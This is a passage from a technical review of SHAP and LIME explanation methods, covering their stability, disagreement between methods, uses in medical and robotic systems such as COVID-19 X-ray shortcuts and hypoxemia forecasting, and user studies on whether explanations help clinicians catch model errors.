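Here e(x) is the list of scores for case x, and the maximum is over all cases x′ within a small distance of x. If the inputs differ by 0.1 and the scores by 0.3, the ratio is 3. The estimate is the largest ratio a search can find, so a low value means similar inputs get similar explanations.

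Most of the methods they tested were not robust in this sense, and LIME and SHAP were less robust than gradient-based methods. Both gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. When they added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but LIME's explanation changed greatly.

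For a method that uses random sampling, part of this ratio may come from random variation between runs. If the explanations from two LIME runs on the same input typically differ by 0.002, and two inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio will be about 2 even if the change of input had no effect. Averaging several runs at each point before calculating the ratio would reduce this variation.

The rest may come from the model. A random forest's output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold, so a faithful explanation may have to jump too. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that exact SHAP scores can change only so fast if the model is smooth. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the scores for d features change by at most 2√d · L, using Euclidean distance, which is 6L for nine features. For a smoothed version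 of LIME, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a limit that rises as the model gets steeper or the neighbourhood narrower.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains, and thought the answer depends on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for faults needs to see sudden changes in the model's behaviour. Someone using the model to learn about a disease may prefer an explanation that leaves them out. In a safety assessment, these sudden changes are usually the more important part of the model's behaviour, because a medical device that reacts sharply to a tiny change in a sensor reading may be dangerous.

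Patel's main experiment shows how to separate a real change from noise. He rounded each person's age to the middle of a bin without retraining the model. With three bins of equal width, SHAP's score for age typically changed 59 times as much as it did between reruns. This was not an error, as Patel proved that for KernelSHAP, rounding this way is equivalent to explaining the original model with rounded ages in both the case and the background. LIME's score for age also changed, but in four of the six binning schemes the change was no larger than its variation between reruns.

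The rounding changed the predicted class for only 5.8% of people, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the order of the features changed but the sizes of their scores hardly did. Reporting only a rank correlation or only a distance could therefore miss a problem that the other measure would reveal.

### Retraining the model

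Training also involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data can be equally accurate but rely on different features. For example, the robot's two proximity sensors always give the same reading, so one model may use only sensor A and another only sensor B. Their explanations should then differ.

Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when they retrained the model and when they reran SHAP. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, although this depended on the kind of model. Rerunning SHAP had the larger effect on the two datasets with about 45,000 cases. A developer with a few hundred patients would therefore gain little from more background cases if the main problem is that the data do not determine which features the model should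 use.

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) splits the total variance of a score into two parts. The first is the variance between models in the score's average over reruns, and the second is the average variance between reruns on the same model. To estimate both parts, a developer has to train several models and run the explainer several times on each. One run per model gives only the total.

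A regulator normally assesses one particular trained model, so an explanation of that model is not wrong just because other models are possible. But if the manufacturer retrains the model for an update, the old explanations may no longer apply, even if the accuracy stays the same.

### Switching between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They did not expect equal scores, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

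The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top features, as in this invented example, where the sign shows the direction of the effect:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Heart rate (+) | Age (+) | Blood pressure (−) |
| SHAP | Heart rate (−) | Blood pressure (−) | Temperature (+) |

- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear on both lists, here two out of three.
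- Rank agreement also requires the same position, so only heart rate counts and the result is one out of three.
- Sign agreement requires the same direction but not the same position, so only blood pressure counts.
- Signed rank agreement requires both, so it is zero.

The other two measures compare how the two methods order a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

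Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to tables, text and images. They used enough samples for the scores to settle, so random variation between runs can't explain much of the disagreement between methods. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. On news articles, signed rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images, where both scored large patches rather than single pixels, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82.

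LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they can disagree without either explanation being wrong. They can also produce the same misleading ranking, so agreement does not prove that they are right.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS. When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time. Participants commonly said they chose a method because it had a better theory or was newer, because its explanation matched their intuition, or because LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model, and choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model.

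Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is very small, but it suggests that developers should choose the method before seeing the results and explain their choice. If two explanations still conflict on something important, the developer can change the disputed feature and run the model again.

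*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree. This may help if it produces a simpler model that is easier to explain. But once agreement is a training goal, it is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### The perfectly stable explanation

A program that ignores the model can pass all these tests, even if the model has learned nothing. Suppose the program lists heart rate, blood pressure and age, with the same scores, for every patient. Its reruns always agree, its VSI is 100, its Lipschitz estimate is zero, and retraining the model doesn't change its output.

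Real methods can have a milder version of this problem. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared explanations with the known workings of logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probability model. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three methods tested, but its explanations were the most accurate. An assessor who chose the most robust method would have rejected the most accurate one. Assessors therefore need to pair a stability test with one in which the explanation should change, such as replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers.

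## What have SHAP and LIME revealed in medical and robotic systems?

SHAP, LIME and related methods have helped researchers notice that models relied on snow, e-mail headers and the letters printed on X-rays. In the best-documented cases, the researchers then confirmed the fault with another test, such as editing the image. But most published uses in medicine and robotics present explanations that agree with what experts already believed. Few researchers have planted known faults and counted how many the explanations exposed, so the share of faults that the methods miss is largely unknown.

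### The husky and the wolf

In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

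| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half of the students had already suspected the snow, so for them LIME mainly strengthened a guess. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and a second look alone might have helped. The study shows that people can recognise an obvious fault from an explanation, but the researchers discovered nothing new about the classifier and had no reason to repair it.

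The newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" is a better example of a repaired model. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME explanations to online workers with no training in machine learning, who marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice with new workers. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on separate web pages improved.

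The researchers also cleaned the data by hand, which raised accuracy on the web pages from 57.3% to 69.0% but lowered it on the newsgroup messages from 94.0% to 88.6%. Anyone who tested the two classifiers only on the newsgroup messages would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

### Low blood oxygen during surgery

Anaesthesiologists monitor a patient's blood oxygen, but the monitor only shows a fall once it has begun. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) described Prescience, a system that gives earlier warning by estimating the risk that oxygen saturation will drop to 92% or lower in the next five minutes. They developed it with data from 53,126 operations at two hospitals, and it uses 3,905 features during surgery.

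Prescience explains each prediction with Shapley scores, which it estimates by sampling. It treats all the features from one measurement, such as several moving averages of blood oxygen, as a single feature. For absent features, it uses values from 20 typical cases that summarise the dataset. Using this summary saves time but can bias the scores, as Hwang and colleagues found with credit data. An explanation takes less than five seconds, which is fast enough for a five-minute forecast.

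In one operation, the predicted risk of low oxygen rose suddenly. According to the scores, most of the rise came from a drop in the amount of gas the patient exhaled with each breath. The patient's oxygen then fell as predicted, but this didn't confirm the explanation, because a model's prediction can be correct even when the explanation of it is wrong.

To check the explanations, Lundberg and colleagues replaced one measurement at a time with values from other cases and compared the change in the model's output with the measurement's Shapley score. The two agreed well, with an R² of 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for the oxygen concentration of the inhaled gas. But this test closely resembles how the scores are calculated, so it is weak evidence that they are faithful to the model.

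Most of what the model had learned was expected. Four anaesthesiologists listed the factors they consider, and their list broadly matched the model's most important features, including current blood oxygen, body mass index and age. *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning* (2017) provides separate evidence for the top feature, blood oxygen, by describing a model that matched anaesthesiologists using blood-oxygen readings alone.

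Surprisingly, predictions made before surgery depended heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. A ranking of how much each feature contributed to the model's accuracy showed this, not the Shapley scores of individual patients. Lundberg and colleagues did not treat the dependence as a fault, because one hospital is a major trauma centre whose patients are more prone to low oxygen. The hospital hardly affected predictions made during surgery, presumably because the live measurements captured the same difference. The feature could still cause problems at a third hospital, because the model was not trained on data from there.

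The comparison with the anaesthesiologists also exposed a gap in the data. The anaesthesiologists ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth among the risks to consider before surgery, but neither was important in the model, because the hospital records captured them poorly. The scores alone could not have revealed this, since a harmless condition and a badly recorded one can both score low.

Prescience also associated high concentrations of inhaled oxygen with a higher risk of low blood oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues suggested that the patients who received more oxygen may already have been at greater risk. An explanation can describe this pattern correctly, but a doctor who reduced the oxygen supply because of it could harm the patient. The researchers had tested Prescience only on recorded operations and called for trials during live ones.

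### COVID-19 models that relied on X-ray markers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way and found that most of the models' performance came from irrelevant differences between images. The training data combined negative X-rays from one American hospital with 408 positive ones from publications and websites, so any difference between the two sources was a clue to the diagnosis.

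The first sign of trouble was a drop in accuracy. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain, and DeGrave and colleagues then used explanations to find out why. Their method was Expected Gradients, which the SHAP library provides under the name GradientExplainer as an approximation to SHAP values. The score for pixel i is the average, over many background images x′ and random numbers α between 0 and 1, of

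(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to pixel i at x′ + α(x − x′))

The method blends a background image into the patient's image. During the blend, it measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel and multiplies this by that pixel's total change. The background images were X-rays without COVID-19 from the training data.

The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues tested two of these clues by editing X-rays. They compared each edit with 1,000 similar edits that used random patches of the same size:

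| Edit | Predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put the marker from a negative X-ray on a positive one | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Put the marker from a positive X-ray on a negative one | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Move the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

These effects are very large for changes with no medical meaning, although each row describes only one example. In a separate check without heat maps, the researchers trained a network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the markers and image borders too. The COVID-19 models then usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

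Testing at another hospital would not have revealed every shortcut. Both datasets had similar differences in patient position between positive and negative X-rays, so a model that relied on position could still do well on the new data. Explanations are especially useful for finding such faults because accuracy figures don't show them.

DeGrave and colleagues found that simpler models lost just as much performance on new data, so they recommended better data collection and more clinically relevant labels. They did not report a repaired model.

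Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each test for one type of shortcut. If a classifier can separate positive from negative X-rays, the shortcut is present. The classifiers found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method needs neither SHAP nor LIME, but it finds only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for, and it does not show whether a particular model uses them.

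### What newer medical studies report

Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed research up to March 2026 in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* and found that SHAP was the dominant explanation method, but that there was no standard way to evaluate the explanations. Many studies use SHAP to make a model easier to understand rather than to look for errors. For example, *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Risk Assessment Tool* predicts deaths among older patients with low blood oxygen after surgery. Its conclusion credits SHAP with improving the model's interpretability and clinical relevance, and mentions no fault that SHAP revealed.

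A surprising feature ranking may reflect the model rather than the disease. Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features from 1,500 people. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index last in two of them, third in another and seventh in the fourth. For one person, LIME showed alcohol consumption as evidence for a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. A researcher who had trained only one of these models might have reported its result as a medical finding.

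External validation normally tests the predictions but not the explanations, so it does not settle this. As an exception, Chapagai and colleagues examined heat maps at a new hospital and found that they mostly failed to flag wrong predictions.

### Obstacles and sensor readings as features

In robotics, a feature can be an object near the robot. In *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, Halilović and Krivić used LIME to explain why a wheeled robot left its planned route. The robot has a global plan for the whole journey and a local planner that adjusts the path around obstacles. LIME divides a map of the surroundings into obstacle segments. When it replaces a segment with free space, the local planner calculates a new path. LIME explains the path's deviation, measured as the total distance between points on the local path and the nearest points on the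 global plan.

In one test, a bin blocked the doorway the robot was supposed to use, so it took another doorway. LIME gave the bin a large positive coefficient because the robot would have followed the original plan without it. Another obstacle contributed less. These results are easy to understand, and a person can easily check them by moving the bin and running the planner again. They confirmed expected behaviour and did not expose a fault. The planner was also conventional software, not a trained model.

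LIME was too slow to run while the robot was moving. The planner produces a new path every 200 milliseconds, and LIME has to rerun the planner on every altered map. Halilović and Krivić therefore trained a neural network on 240 examples to imitate LIME's pictures. It takes 250 milliseconds per picture, so it can explain about four of every five paths. But the researchers judged its pictures only by eye. The network also never runs the planner on altered maps, so if the planner behaved strangely in a new situation, the network might still produce a normal-looking explanation.

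Learned controllers use sensor readings as features. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) describes a drone controller that learned to avoid obstacles by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards and penalties. The controller's inputs are a depth image and six numbers describing the drone's speed, turning rate and goal position. It outputs a forward speed, a vertical speed and a turning rate ten times per second. Each output needs its own set of scores, because an obstacle might affect the turning rate but not the vertical speed.

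He et al. chose DeepSHAP for its speed. They described the explanations as useful and reasonable, a judgement about plausibility. By the end of training, the controller reached its goal in about 75% of simulated flights. The failed flights would be the most valuable to explain, because a developer could check whether removing the suspected cause prevents the crash.

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) passes the SHAP scores for a drone's decisions to a second program that looks for manipulated inputs. The scores don't have to be faithful for this use, as long as manipulation changes them recognisably. Developers can measure that directly by attacking the drone and counting how many attacks the program detects.

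### Sequences of actions

A medical classifier usually makes one prediction about a case, but a robot's actions affect its next inputs. The most common approach, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to calculate SHAP scores separately for every state in a run. For the drone, a one-minute flight would produce 600 states and 1,800 sets of scores. A one-second near-collision would account for only ten of those states and hardly affect the average scores for the flight.

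The scores for a single action also can't show why the robot got into a dangerous position. Suppose a robot turns into a narrow passage because of a faulty map and brakes five seconds later because a person is in the way. An explanation of the braking would attribute it to the person, although the mistake was the earlier turn.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, therefore distinguish three things to explain: the robot's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and the robot's prediction of the outcome. A common measure of the outcome is the return, which adds up future rewards and gives later ones less weight:

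G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 for a collision on the sixth step lowers the return by about 5.9. Beechey and colleagues show that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes, and that some confused the three targets.

Averaging actions can also make a sensor look necessary for safety when it isn't. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar and uses a sensor to detect which side has more room. It steers left (−1) half of the time and right (+1) the other half. SHAP compares its action with the average of 0, which means driving straight into the pillar. When the robot turns right, the sensor's score is 1, as if the sensor had prevented a crash. But if both sides are wide enough, the sensor affects only which way the robot turns. Without it, the robot could pick either side and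 still arrive safely.

Developers can also use the scores to simplify or improve a controller. *ReShap* (2026) calculates SHAP scores for every recorded state and fits readable surrogates, such as decision trees, to the controller's actions in all of those states. *Explainable AI* describes a controller for turbulent flow whose developers used SHAP to find the most influential structures in the flow and then changed the reward accordingly, which led to very effective control. The scores did lead to a different model here, but they served as a design aid and had not exposed an error.

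### Faults in the machine

In industrial systems, "fault detection" usually means finding a fault in the equipment, not in the model. A model of normal operation raises an alarm when a reading looks wrong, and SHAP indicates which sensor is responsible.

*Diagnostic Digital Twin for Anomaly Detection in Floating Offshore Wind Energy* (2024) turns this into explicit rules for a wind turbine. When the model for a signal raises an alarm, the software attributes the alarm to that signal if it accounts for more than 70% of the total size of the scores. If another input's score is more than 1.2 times its highest value in normal operation, that input is the likely source, but the software needs confirmation from the models for other signals. Engineers can easily test such rules by disturbing a known sensor and checking which one the software identifies.

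*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) applied SHAP to signals from a nuclear reactor. The researchers falsified some of the signals and found that these had negative SHAP scores, while the genuine ones had scores near zero. They warned that an anomaly is not necessarily a falsified signal and needs further analysis. *ASTRO* (2026) presents a SHAP plot for a confirmed attack on an industrial plant, in which the attacked sensors and the pumps connected to them scored highest. The researchers already knew where the attack was, so the plot confirmed what they expected, and one plot can't show how often SHAP scores would be highest for the wrong sensor.

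These applications are useful, but they don't show that SHAP can find faults in a model, because a model that relies on a dangerous shortcut could still help to locate a broken sensor.

### Policies driven by cameras and language

Many newer robots use a policy, or learned controller, that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs movements. LIME and SHAP can in principle be applied to any such policy by treating image patches and words as features, but the results with path planners and small drone controllers don't easily extend to these policies.

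Removing a feature may change the task. Without the word "cup", the instruction no longer specifies what to move, so a large change in the robot's movement is to be expected. Covering the cup with a grey patch has a similar effect.

Many of these policies also choose movements partly at random. Halilović and Krivić had to avoid planners that rely on random sampling, because with those planners they could not tell whether an obstacle or chance had changed the path. A developer can fix the random seed or average many runs, but averaging multiplies the computing time. If one run of the policy takes 0.1 seconds, the 1,000 altered images that LIME uses by default take 100 seconds, although running several at once would shorten this. That is fast enough for investigating a recorded accident but too slow for explaining actions as they happen.

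The output is also harder to summarise. A policy that plans seven joint movements for each of the next ten time steps has 70 outputs, each with its own scores. Developers would have to choose one important quantity to explain, such as the gripper's distance from a person's hand. They could then test a suspected shortcut directly by moving the cup, changing the background or rewording the instruction.

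### Why successes don't give a detection rate

A detection rate depends on both the number of faults that the explanations exposed and the number they missed. Published cases mostly supply only the first number, so twenty published discoveries could come from 25 faulty models or from 2,000. Researchers who find a shortcut can publish it, but those who see a reasonable explanation and overlook a fault usually don't know there is anything to report.

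Planting faults solves this problem, because the researchers then know how many there are. Ribeiro and colleagues did a simple version with product reviews, using readable models that relied on at most ten words for any prediction. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. The result is encouraging, but the models were simple, and LIME used 15,000 altered copies per explanation, three times the current default.

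In another experiment, they added ten meaningless features that predicted the answer in the training data but not in the final test. They then trained pairs of models that were almost equally accurate on the validation data, but one was at least five percentage points more accurate in the final test. A simulated user tried to pick the better model from the explanations. Across 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than a simpler method. However, the simulated user always recognised the meaningless features, and a doctor or engineer might not.

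A fair test also needs models without the fault. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, every method highlighted the watermark even when training would not have taught the network to use it as a shortcut. A study that included only networks trained to rely on the watermark would have reported perfect detection and missed all the false alarms.

The number of planted faults also matters. If explanations expose all of ten planted faults, the true detection rate for faults of that kind could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is at least 95%, they would have to expose 59 out of 59. Even that result would apply only to similar faults, and researchers tend to plant ones that are easy to see in an explanation, such as reliance on a watermark or a patch of snow. When a model misjudges a rare combination of ordinary vital signs, no such feature reveals the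 fault.

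## Do the explanations help clinicians and operators catch errors?

In most experiments so far, explanations have not helped people reject a model's wrong advice, although clinicians often like them and feel more confident with them. This matters because developers often offer human oversight as a safeguard, and some laws require it.

Researchers have measured whether people like the system, follow its advice, decide correctly and reject wrong advice. Only the last two bear directly on safety, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right for 90 of them. A doctor who follows 80% of both the correct and the incorrect advice makes 74 correct decisions and rejects two of the ten wrong recommendations. If adding explanations leads the doctor to follow all the advice, correct decisions rise to 90, but the doctor no longer catches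 any of the model's errors.

### Liking the explanations

Clinicians tend to like SHAP. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other staff praised its bars and colours, and many said the explanations matched their clinical experience, though one participating clinician admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of the 12 cardiologists who read reports based on SHAP scores agreed that the reports increased trust in the model. LIME did less well in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), where ten clinicians gave its explanations 3.1 out of 5 and SHAP's global plots 4.5. One comment was that LIME was too technical for routine use.

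These ratings don't show whether a clinician would notice a mistake. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found that the studies were also small, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence but often increased mental effort.

### Following the advice

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some patients without advice, some with the doses other doctors had given, some with an AI's suggestion and some with both a suggestion and an explanation. The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one. How useful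 the doctors found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice.

The explanation listed five features, as a SHAP plot might, but used a different method, picking the features on which the patient was closest to the average of a group of similar patients. Some doctors remarked that the chosen features made no physiological sense, which may be why the list did not persuade anyone further. Because there is no agreed best dose for sepsis, the experiment could measure how much the doctors were influenced but not whether that influence was good or bad.

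*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested SHAP with 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribe blood products before operations. They made each decision before and after seeing the AI's advice, which came alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice most readily when it included the clinical explanation. Higher acceptance improves safety only when the advice is right, and the study did not measure correctness.

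### Deliberately biased predictions

The largest clinical experiment tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. The model was systematically biased in three of those six. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

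| Model | Explanation | Change from 73.0% baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 points |
| Standard | Heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased | None | −11.3 points |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when the heat maps were shown (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may therefore have helped, but even a gain of 7.2 points would make up less than two-thirds of the loss.

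The problem was visible in the heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so they may have had no reason to treat a highlighted bone as a warning.

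Explanations also failed to help people catch errors in other experiments with wrong advice. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* paired deliberately bad antidepressant recommendations with explanations, and Nagendran and colleagues note that the explanations did not protect the clinicians from the bad advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right in 33.67% of the cases that the AI got wrong, both before and after they saw an explanation.

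The heat-map result applies most directly to SHAP and LIME on images, where both methods also produce heat maps. It applies less well to tables of patient data, where each bar in a chart is labelled with a feature such as "age" or "hospital". A clinician looking at a bright patch over a rib has to work out what the model used in that area. SHAP might therefore expose a bias more clearly in a table, but showing this would take an experiment like Jabbour's with bar charts and planted biases.

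Nearly all the students in the wolf and husky experiment mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's explanations, which seems to contradict Jabbour's result. But the students were asked to judge the classifier, and they saw ten predictions side by side. A doctor has to judge one patient at a time, and may see only a harmless oddity where ten cases would show an obvious pattern.

### SHAP and the accuracy of decisions

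*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of SHAP, though mostly outside medicine. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as suspicious payments and loan applications. They always saw the model's score, and in most reviews they also saw a SHAP bar chart with short written reasons, based on one of eight value functions.

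None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation, and none of these ratios differed clearly from 1. However, three versions multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. One of these three used the conditional averages that can give a score to a feature the model never uses.

The experiment does not rule out a useful benefit. For the version with the best accuracy, the reported error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio. If analysts were right 80% of the time without explanations, that range means they might be right 77% to 87% of the time with them.

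Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign of this bias, but it doesn't prove that the analysts accepted wrong scores more often. They made many more mistakes when the model's score was far from the truth, perhaps because they followed the model or because the same cases were hard for both the analysts and the model.

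Averages can also hide large differences between people. In Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues' *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the gain. The explanations were matching pieces of training images with heat maps, so the result is only weak evidence about SHAP scores in particular.

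Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, whereas ratings and behaviour were unrelated in the sepsis experiment. This study had only ten participants, so one or two people could have produced the pattern. None of the characteristics the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use them to decide who should see explanations.

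### Stopping unsafe doses

Doctors can be good at rejecting dangerous AI advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher and a screen showing AI recommendations. Each physician treated six patients, and the AI recommended an extreme dose for two of them. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted.

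The explanations may have contributed little to this result, because the physicians could have recognised an extreme dose from their own training. Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, so the study could not compare decisions made with and without them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small to detect reliably with so few people.

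The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, but a hospital would not use a system that gave unsafe advice so often. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved the same way would stop about 8 unsafe ones and 287 safe ones. After many false alarms, they might become less willing to stop a recommendation.

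### Why errors get past people

An explanation can accurately describe why a model produced an output even when the output is wrong. Suppose a patient's heart rate is fast because they have just climbed the stairs, but the model's inputs don't include the climb. SHAP may correctly attribute a high risk score to the heart rate, but only a clinician who knows about the stairs can see that the score is wrong.

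Plausible explanations can make errors harder to catch because they raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. The clearest evidence comes from explanations written by language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more convincing an explanation was, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. People rated their understanding of how the AI had reached its answer highest when the explanation had been produced separately from that answer.

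Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study that found a similar effect when people without medical training diagnosed skin conditions. Wrong AI answers lowered their accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with a written one. Primary-care physicians were less affected. SHAP's bar charts may be less persuasive than fluent prose, but many products turn SHAP scores into sentences, which could have the same effect.

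Reading an explanation also takes effort. In the experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the version of SHAP that replaced absent features with zero lengthened the typical review by about 16%, and participants found it confusing. Explanations added little time in the sepsis and ultrasound experiments, so mental effort may be a bigger problem than delay, and a tired doctor can avoid that effort by ignoring the explanation.

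Even people who read the scores carefully may misunderstand them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees a SHAP score for a patient's age in a heart disease prediction. The doctor might assume that patients of similar age would get similar scores, that the score rises steadily with age, or that it measures the effect of ageing on the disease. None of these follows from the score. The last mistake is the most dangerous when the feature is one a doctor can change, such as the oxygen supply during surgery.

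Researchers also make mistakes about SHAP scores. Salih and colleagues advise users to focus on the order of the scores because the scores do not represent the features' weights. But the sizes matter, because scores of 0.40 and 0.02 give the same order as scores of 0.21 and 0.20, even though one feature accounts for nearly all of the total in the first case.

Few studies check for such misunderstandings. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters, but nobody tested whether they understood the explanations.

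### When explanations helped

SHAP plots helped clinicians compare two models. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained pairs of models to predict ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. One model in each pair had to follow rules supplied by clinicians, for example that a more advanced cancer never raises the predicted chance of survival, and the other did not. Six clinicians saw SHAP plots from both models for 216 patients in total and chose the prediction they thought was better for each patient, without knowing how the models differed.

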